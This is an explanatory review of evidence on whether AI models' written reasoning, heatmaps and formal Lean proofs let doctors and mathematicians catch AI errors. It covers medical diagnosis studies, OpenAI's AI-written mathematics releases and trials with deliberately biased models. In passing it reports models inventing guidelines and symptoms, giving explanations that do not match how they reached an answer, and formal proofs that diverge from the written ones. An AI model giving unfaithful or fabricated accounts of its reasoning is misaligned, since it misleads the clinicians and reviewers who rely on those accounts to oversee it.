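Newer models have generally received better grades. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended appropriate management in every case and Gemini Pro 3 in 98% of cases. Two assessors rated 61% of Claude's reasoning and 40% of Gemini's as good. Most of the rest was mediocre, and they rated only four of Gemini's responses and none of Claude's as poor. The assessors agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.88, which gives partial credit for near misses.

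In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, three senior orthopaedic specialists rated the models' understanding and reasoning for patients with low back pain. ChatGPT 5.1 averaged 4.55 out of 5, and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 4.14. *Intelligence without intuition*, a pilot study in physiotherapy, reports typical ratings of "competent" or "proficient" for three reasoning models. But a high average score does not measure how often a correct diagnosis comes with a serious error in the reasoning.

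In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) tested DeepSeek R1 on 100 medical exam questions, and it answered 93 correctly. Their detailed analysis covers only the seven wrong answers, so it can't show how many of the 93 correct ones had flawed reasoning. They also found that longer reasoning was more likely to lead to a wrong answer, and suggest that a response of under 5,000 characters deserves more confidence. That threshold is based on only seven errors, so it needs testing on other questions.

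*MedGuideX* (2026) used a better design to separate reasoning quality from diagnostic accuracy. Two physicians compared explanations from GPT-5 and a model trained on clinical guidelines for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. The physicians did not know which model had written which explanation. The paper reports that the guideline training produced visibly better reasoning. In a separate test, GPT-5's explanations included only 51% of the important steps that clinicians had listed for the same cases. However, a missing step is not necessarily a mistake, and a language model scored the explanations.

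*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that scores for diagnosis and reasoning never differed by three points or more across 3,033 combinations of a case and a model. The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern matching, but it does not. The models had to justify their diagnoses, and they scored well on reasoning if they cited the patient's data and closely matched an expert panel's reasoning. A model could therefore recognise a familiar pattern, add a textbook justification and score well on both. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly explained addition by carrying the 1, although it had calculated the sum differently.

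Clinicians may also disagree about what good reasoning is. In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, five evaluators graded responses to 15 scenarios with a kappa of only 0.08, which rose to 0.13 when they saw suggested answers. The study attributes the low agreement partly to surgeons having several reasonable ways to treat the same patient. Agreement is easier on specific actions. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, evaluators graded models' advice on blood thinners around the time of surgery. They agreed perfectly about stopping a drug, but kappa was as low as 0.39 for the type of anaesthesia.

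Graders may also prefer longer answers. *Punching Above Its Weight* found no significant difference in accuracy between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on questions about pancreatic cancer. Yet 75% of DeepSeek's responses got full marks for reasoning, compared with 5% of o1's. DeepSeek's responses were typically more than twice as long, which may explain part of the gap.

### What a doctor can catch by reading

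In an invented case, a five-year-old boy who weighs 20 kg has a fever and a cough. A model writes that his X-ray shows haze at the base of the right lung, which suggests bacterial pneumonia, and that resistance to amoxicillin is rare in the area. It cites a guideline recommending 90 mg of amoxicillin per kilogram per day, split into two doses, and prescribes 1,800 mg twice a day.

The boy is severely allergic to penicillin, and amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. A nurse noted that he choked on a peanut ten days ago. The X-ray shows no haze, but his right lung is overinflated, which can happen when an inhaled object traps air.

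| Problem with the reasoning | How the doctor could find it |
|---|---|
| The dose is twice what it should be | Redo the sum: 90 × 20 = 1,800 mg a day, or 900 mg per dose |
| The drug is dangerous for this patient | Check his allergies, as she would before any prescription |
| The guideline does not exist | Search for it |
| The model never mentions the peanut | Read the nurse's note |
| The X-ray shows no haze | Look at the X-ray and interpret it correctly |
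| Resistance to amoxicillin is common in the area | Obtain local laboratory data |

The doctor has a good chance of catching the wrong dose, the allergy and the invented guideline if she reads carefully. *Evidence Is All You Need* (2024) describes real models that invented symptoms and guideline topics when choosing guidelines for medical scans. In one case that Moëll and colleagues reviewed, DeepSeek R1 recommended surgery for a blocked artery in a leg but skipped the blood thinner that should have come first. A reader can also notice when an answer contradicts its explanation. In *Large Language Models in Medical Term Classification and Unexpected Misalignment* (2023), GPT-4 often answered "yes" and then gave reasons that implied "no". Its results improved when the researchers changed the answers to match the reasons.

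The inhaled peanut is harder to catch because nothing in the model's reasoning suggests it. The reasoning also omits the allergy, but doctors routinely ask about allergies before prescribing. A doctor could correct the dose, the drug and the citation and still miss the peanut.

The false statement about the X-ray is worded as confidently as a true one. The doctor has to look at the image herself, since even a heatmap over the right lung would not show whether the model had detected haze. When GPT-4V's answer was right, the image description was the part of its response that was most often wrong. Graders also agreed least on the image descriptions. If the doctor is using the model because no radiologist is available, she may not be able to correct the error.

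Jin and colleagues found some evidence that catching flaws in a model's reasoning requires the same knowledge as answering the question. In specialties where the physician answered more questions correctly, the physician also tended to find more flaws in the reasoning behind GPT-4V's correct answers (rank correlation 0.92). If the pattern is real, the doctors who most need a model's help are the least able to check its reasoning. However, the correlation is based on only nine specialties, which also differed in their questions.

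Readers should not rely on how smoothly a model's reasoning reads. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) used software to look for contradictions between consecutive sentences in the reasoning of seven models on four benchmarks. The models with fewer contradictions were not significantly more accurate. The comparison used averages for each model and benchmark, so it does not show whether a particular answer is more likely to be wrong when its reasoning contains a contradiction.

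Some problems are visible only when several cases are compared. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models reasoned inconsistently about clinically similar patients, which a doctor reading about only one patient could not notice.

### When a textbook justification is enough

A model may recognise pneumonia immediately and compose its reasons afterwards, but those reasons could still be good. Moëll and colleagues note that doctors also switch between quick pattern recognition and slower analysis. If a doctor has a hunch that a patient has pneumonia and then points out crackles in the right lung, a colleague can listen for the crackles, whatever prompted the hunch. Ferdinan and colleagues similarly argue that an imperfect explanation is better than none, because experts can audit it.

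A doctor does not need to know how a model reached its diagnosis if she can confirm the facts it states and they are enough to establish that diagnosis. For example, when a model says that a wrist is broken, she may be able to see the fracture on the X-ray. But the facts about a patient often fit more than one diagnosis. Fever and cough are consistent with both pneumonia and an inhaled peanut, so she also needs to know about any evidence against pneumonia, which a justification written to support that answer may leave out.

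A reasonable argument is also weaker evidence if a model could have made a reasonable argument for a different conclusion. *RareLens* (2026) compared how models assessed patients' risk of rare diseases and found an average of six distinct lines of reasoning per case. Any two models followed the same line in fewer than 25% of cases. A doctor who reads only one model's argument will not see the others.

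The value of the doctor's check therefore depends on how often she would accept the reasoning behind a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and she accepts its reasoning for 72 of those 80.

| Wrong diagnoses that pass her check | Chance that a diagnosis is right if it passes |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 72 / 84 = 86% |
| 2 of 20 | 72 / 74 = 97% |

With the weaker check, reading the reasoning raises her confidence only from 80% to 86%. To know which row applies, she would need to know how often clinicians accept the reasoning behind wrong diagnoses. She can't work this out from the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, which Jin and colleagues emphasise. But that share is a reason not to reject a diagnosis just because she finds a flaw, since doing so would have meant rejecting about 60 of GPT-4V's correct answers.

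Even a sound argument for one diagnosis does not show that the model's next diagnosis will be correct. If the model reached the right answer by a shortcut, the same shortcut could lead it to misdiagnose the next patient and produce an equally fluent explanation. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) found cases in which models answered correctly without using the evidence the software had retrieved for them.

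Grading studies may also overestimate how many errors in reasoning a doctor would catch in practice. The physicians in Jin's study graded GPT-4V's reasoning with the official answer and explanation in front of them, which a doctor seeing a new patient would not have.

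## Mathematical proofs that a machine can check

A doctor who checks a model's reasoning needs medical knowledge and time, and she may still miss an error. In mathematics, a computer can do much of this work. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can test whether every step follows from the ones before it. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, so nobody needs a faithful account of how the model found it.

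### How a proof assistant works

OpenAI uses a proof assistant called Lean. Here is a short Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the theorem. If a is twice some whole number m, and b is twice some whole number n, then a + b is twice m + n. The last line is the proof, which has three steps:

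1. Replace a with 2m, so that the claim becomes 2m + b = 2(m + n).
2. Replace b with 2n, which gives 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
3. Multiply out the bracket. Both sides are now 2m + 2n, so the claim is true.

The third step uses a rule from Lean's library, where it is proved from the definition of whole numbers. Lean expands the three short instructions into a longer proof that uses only a few basic rules of logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof. If the theorem had ended in 2 * (m * n) by mistake, the third step would have failed and Lean would have reported an error. The software or AI model that suggests the steps doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel will reject a bad suggestion.

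An author can write "sorry" in place of any part of a proof, and Lean will assume that the missing part is true. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) therefore counts a formal proof as successful only if Lean accepts it with no "sorry" and no extra axioms.

### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. All ten had Lean proofs with no "sorry" in them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). The company's next large release, announced on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results and was less thoroughly checked. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math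 Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems.

About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors, and promised to correct any errors quickly and keep the earlier versions public.

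OpenAI made its first corrections a day later, withdrawing three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits unnamed experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Lean would normally catch a wrong sign, but Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the three manuscripts belonged to a group without Lean proofs.

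Mathematicians have checked only part of the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He worries mainly about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, who works with Lean at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

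Even the 42% needs care, since a Lean file may cover only part of a result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed 38 of the groups and initially labelled 19 as having a formal proof of the main result. It warns that not all 19 claims were fully inspected, because the survey did not run the files through Lean and had confirmed only partial coverage for two of them.

### When the formal statement means something else

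Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement has the intended meaning. Suppose a hospital wants to prove that its software always gives patients the prescribed dose. A programmer writes the claim as "prescribed − given = 0", using Lean's natural numbers. These can't be negative, so Lean defines 900 − 9,000 as 0, and the statement is true of a patient who was prescribed 900 mg and given 9,000 mg. Lean would accept a correct proof of the statement, but the proof would show only that no patient gets less than the prescribed dose.

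One of the 722 manuscripts has a mismatch of this kind. It requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape made by joining triangles along their edges or corners. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) reports that the Lean version omits the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional, and that OpenAI acknowledges this in its documentation. If the theorem concerns all two-dimensional shapes, the omission is harmless, because a proof for shapes of any dimension covers them too. But if the theorem is that a two-dimensional example exists, the Lean proof may not establish it, because the example it provides could have a different dimension.

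Mistakes in formal statements are common even when people write them carefully. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, and the researchers fixed them before publication. A larger collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 such fixes by October 2026, or about 14 for every 100 statements.

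Checking what a theorem means is still much less work than checking its proof, because a reader can skip the proof and concentrate on the theorem and the definitions it uses. *LeanReviewBench* describes a theorem about Brownian motion, the random movement of particles in a fluid. The theorem depends on a network of 227 items, but a software tool selected only 14 for a person to review.

### When the written proof is different

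A formal proof can also be correct when the written proof is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in the Lean proof instead of translating the error. Lean accepted the proof, but anyone who took this as confirmation of the written version would have been misled.

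Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in a much more important proof, which OpenAI had published in September. The proof is meant to show that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives, or successive rates of change, of another function. The matching estimate in Lean needs five, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code uses a different bound and a different argument.

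OpenAI's result may still be correct. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. In that case, the written proof would be a plausible account of a result that a different argument established, much like Claude's textbook explanation of how it added 36 and 59.

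A proof can be correct without being enlightening. Mathematicians told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that they believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. The lack of insight matters to researchers who want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, as long as its formal statement correctly expresses the theorem.

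### Proofs that only people or models have graded

Without a formal proof, experts or other AI models have to read the written one. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI noted that its answers to ten research problems were hard to verify without expert review. On a second set of ten problems in June, the best model got "six or seven" basically right, according to Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). Research proofs can evidently be hard to mark simply as right or wrong.

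Later checks have found errors that earlier reviews missed. The first two rows below come from the *Annals* dataset, and the other two from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which describes an AI proof checker called OSVerify.

| What was reviewed | Earlier review | What a later check found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 papers in a leading mathematics journal | The journal's referees | 7 omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false |
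| 50 Lean translations of their theorems | The researchers who wrote them | 11 contained mistakes |
| 11 OpenAI preprints | OpenAI's internal review | All 11 contained a nontrivial mistake, but the main conclusions survived |
| Draft of a proof about the Manin constant | 12 rounds of checks by AI models | An error that affected three places |

The last row suggests that repeating an AI review adds less protection than one might expect. If each of the 12 rounds had an independent 30% chance of catching the error, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.7^12, or about 1.4%. Either the error was very hard to find or the models tended to miss the same kinds of errors. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated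 it. These are individual successes, so they don't show how often OSVerify misses errors or raises false alarms.

AI reviewers can also reject a proof without good reason. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October release, and the model called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". The model's opinion alone does not show whether the result is wrong.

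Lean can also reject correct mathematics when the author translates a step badly or leaves out a detail that a human reader would fill in. *LeanPRM* (2026) examined steps in AI-written proofs that Lean had rejected. Among the steps that appeared to fail because of the translation, 77% to 93% were sound, depending on the type of failure. So although a proof that passes Lean is strong evidence that the formal statement is true, a failed proof is much weaker evidence that the mathematics is wrong.

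### Which parts of a decision a machine can check

Some parts of a high-stakes decision also follow from fixed rules. When a model doubles a dose, as it did for the 20 kg boy with a cough, software can redo the calculation. A hospital could go further and prove that its dose calculator never exceeds 90 mg per kilogram per day, whatever weight the staff enter. But if a nurse enters the boy's weight in pounds, the calculator will treat him as a 44 kg child and recommend 1,980 mg per dose instead of 900 mg. The proof will still be valid, because it covers the calculation, not the weight the nurse entered.

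Software can also check whether a cited paper exists. This is increasingly useful, since an audit described by Retraction Watch found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim is harder, because someone has to understand both the paper and the claim.

A program can also prove whether a decision followed a legal or financial rule, if the rule's terms are precise. Suppose a lender may refuse a loan as unaffordable only if the repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's monthly income. The lender refuses an applicant who earns $4,000 a month and would repay $1,500. The limit is $1,600, so a program can show that the refusal broke the rule, and she can use the calculation to contest it. But if $500 of her income is overtime and the rule covers only regular pay, the limit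 falls to $1,400 and the refusal was allowed. The program can apply either definition of income, but a lawyer or a court may have to decide which one the rule means.

A prognosis is different because it does not follow from the facts in a patient's record. Two patients with identical records can leave intensive care on the same day, and one may return while the other recovers. Software can confirm that a model's arithmetic produces a 28.1% chance of a safe discharge, but researchers can find out whether such estimates are accurate only by comparing many of them with the patients' outcomes. Creditworthiness is also a prediction, and a lender must decide how much risk to accept.

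Writing the prediction in Lean would not solve this problem. A developer could add an axiom that every patient with an estimate above 85% is safe to leave, and Lean would accept a proof that a particular patient is safe. The proof would be no more reliable than the axiom, which is the model's prediction in another form.

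## Doctors shown explanations of wrong predictions

Since software can't confirm most diagnoses, the doctor is often the last person who can stop a model's mistake from reaching the patient. An explanation is supposed to help her notice the mistake, for example by showing that the model relied on something irrelevant. Researchers can test this by giving doctors wrong predictions, showing explanations to only some of the doctors, and comparing how many errors each group makes.

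### A trial with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey about nine patients with acute respiratory failure, meaning that the patients' lungs no longer worked properly. Participants read each patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results and looked at the chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

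Participants assessed the first two cases without AI, to measure their normal accuracy. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague, The Hospitalist reports. Three of the six predictions were from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had biased on purpose. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction.

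One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. A doctor might therefore see a high pneumonia score for an 82-year-old with heart failure, next to an X-ray with the collarbones and spine highlighted.

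| What participants saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without heatmaps, the biased models lowered participants' diagnostic accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Most of the loss came from participants diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so this could be chance, or the real benefit could be as large as 7 points. Even with heatmaps, participants did clearly worse using the biased models than with no AI.

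These heatmaps correctly showed that the model was using bones and not lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the problem to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model. They did not, possibly because heatmaps from good models also highlight areas outside the disease, as the Stanford comparison with radiologists found. Doctors who are used to overlooking misplaced highlights may overlook these too.

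The participants were young (median age 34) and were answering a web survey instead of treating patients. Results might be worse on real wards. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure would probably compound such errors.

### Later trials with doctors and students

Since then, researchers have tested written explanations from language models as well as heatmaps. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, which about 70% did. Physicians who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones, so the course evidently did not fully protect them. But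 the trial compared good advice with bad advice, so it can't show whether the explanations made the bad advice more persuasive.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included a group without explanations. Among 111 medical students, misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it. For the students who read misleading explanations, confidence did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

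More experienced clinicians may be harder to mislead. In a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, a team led by Orson Xu of Columbia University tested primary care clinicians and non-experts on photographs of skin conditions. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the clinicians resisted incorrect AI assistance and did best with a prediction and no explanation. Non-experts became more accurate with every type of explanation, but mainly because they deferred to a model that was usually right. They deferred most when a language model wrote the explanation, and with these explanations they were also more confident in their wrong answers.

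Xu suggests that clinicians compare the explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas non-experts use it to form an opinion. That is plausible, but the clinicians in the Jabbour trial still followed the biased models. Expertise also may not account for the whole difference between the two groups in the skin study, because they had different tasks. Non-experts decided whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians listed possible diagnoses.

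Much of the other evidence is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the last increase was not significant.

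Explanations have sometimes helped specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was significant but uneven, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

### Fraud analysts and visual puzzles

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on fraud, credit and other risks. Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of Shapley values and a few written reasons. They marked each case as a risk or not and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

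The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in hidden inputs. None made people's decisions more accurate than they were with no explanation, but explanations consistently made people more confident. Versions that scored well on technical measures such as faithfulness were not reliably the ones people found clear or useful. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had no obvious commercial reason to look for this result.

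Extra confidence could do harm even without over-reliance if it makes an analyst less likely to ask a colleague or reopen a case.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar gap with visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. In their first experiment, 27 master's students chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then fell to 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

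In the second experiment, 100 students each solved ten hard puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four groups saw the AI's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. The researchers measured agreement, which is how often participants chose the AI's answer when it was right, and error recovery, which is how often they found the right answer when the AI was wrong. Participants who read a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability of each possible answer.

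This result is weaker evidence against written explanations than it looks, because the difference in recovery across the four AI groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations also came with predictions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came with predictions from another network, so one group's errors may have been easier to spot than the other's.

The two measures together determine overall accuracy. If a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then

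accuracy = a × agreement + (1 − a) × recovery

The group with explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy was 0.6 × 84.2% + 0.4 × 16.2%, or 57.0%. The group with probabilities agreed with 75.8% of the right answers but corrected more of the errors, so its accuracy was 60.5%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the participants had behaved in the same way, the first group would have been 77.4% accurate and the second 72.0%. Explanations would then have looked like the better choice, although people who read them corrected fewer than half as many errors. A hospital that measures only average accuracy could easily miss this over-reliance.

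### Why people accept a wrong answer with an explanation

An explanation can make a model look competent even if nobody checks it. In the skin study, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A sentence such as "the irregular features are consistent with melanoma" sounds like a specialist's remark but is too general to contradict anything in the photograph.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the effect of tone by planting flaws in written reasoning. Each of 800 online participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation and an AI's verdict on whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, with its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained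 an error, whether they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |

Phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, but they did not change how much people said they trusted the system. A company that surveyed its users about trust would therefore have missed the effect.

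Missing steps were much harder to spot than contradictions or inventions, and some of the 39.4% may have been guessing, since 15.5% reported an error where there was none. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in models' unaltered reasoning. A doctor faces the same difficulty when a model's explanation for a pneumonia diagnosis omits that the patient choked on a peanut.

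Agreeing with a conclusion can also keep people from noticing bad reasoning. Participants who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system (correlation 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29). A person who already believes that a patient has pneumonia has little reason to look for mistakes in an argument that supports that diagnosis. However, participants answered the question about errors first, so spotting a mistake may instead have led them to reject the verdict. The question also prompted them to look for errors, and doctors normally get no such prompt on screen.

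Checking takes effort too. Suppose a model is wrong in one case out of 20, and a careful check catches half of its errors. A doctor then has to check 40 cases, on average, to catch one error, which takes two hours at three minutes per check. In 38 of those cases, she learns only that the model was right. With a full waiting room, she may reasonably decide to read the conclusion and move on. A longer explanation makes this worse unless it helps her find errors faster.

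### When checking is easier than solving

An explanation should help most when checking it takes much less work than solving the problem. For example, if a model points to a fracture, the doctor can look there and see it. A heatmap spread over both lungs saves her little work, because she still has to read the whole image to decide whether the patient has pneumonia.

The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues fits this idea. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Six answers were right and four were wrong.

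| Support | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group with a language model's explanations did better than ChatGPT-5's 60%. Those students followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument, so a reader can compare each step with the text. For the visual puzzles, readers had to turn a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions, which Cohen and colleagues suggest may have taken extra mental effort.

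Ease of checking is probably only one cause. An expert's explanation of an LSAT question should also be easy to compare with the text, yet it helped much less. Students rated the experts' explanations as less clear, so the quality of the writing may have mattered. The two tasks also used different models and involved different kinds of errors. A smaller problem is that the paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, possibly by mistake. A stricter experiment would keep the question and the AI's answer the same and change only how hard the explanation is to check. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

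The strongest medical evidence that written reasoning helps comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 published cases each. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

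Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to find and correct GPT-4's errors, but their detailed results provide little support for this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning. With the plain diagnosis, they followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Asking for reasoning also changed GPT-4's diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. In cases where the format didn't affect whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning had no significant benefit. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning in a separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. So the reasoning may have made radiologists more accurate, perhaps by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses, without making them better at rejecting wrong ones.

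### Confidence, delay and second opinions

A hospital could show how confident the model is instead of explaining its answer. A probability takes a second to read and doesn't sound like an expert's argument. A probability helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which may be why probabilities worked relatively well on the visual puzzles and poorly on the LSAT. On the puzzles, the model often spread its probabilities over several answers, but ChatGPT-5 frequently gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

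Doctors could also be shown how well the model has performed on past patients. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared showing this information with two types of explanation among 121 participants. One type listed how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and the other showed similar examples. Despite the paper's title, participants in all three groups correctly identified nearly the same share of sick patients, 60% to 62%. The large improvement the paper reports was over a simple clinical rule without AI.

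Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accuracy on the visual puzzles would have changed if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and kept the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The whole gain would have come from accepting more of the AI's right answers, since recovery from its errors would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The researchers used answers they had already collected, so nobody has tested how people would behave if they knew software was making some of the decisions.

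Another option is to delay the recommendation until the doctor has written down her own diagnosis. In the skin study, people deferred more to the AI when they saw the explanation before making a diagnosis. The researchers suggest asking for a hypothesis first and then using AI to point out other possibilities. The doctor then examines the patient's X-ray before seeing the model's answer, and has her own diagnosis to compare with it.

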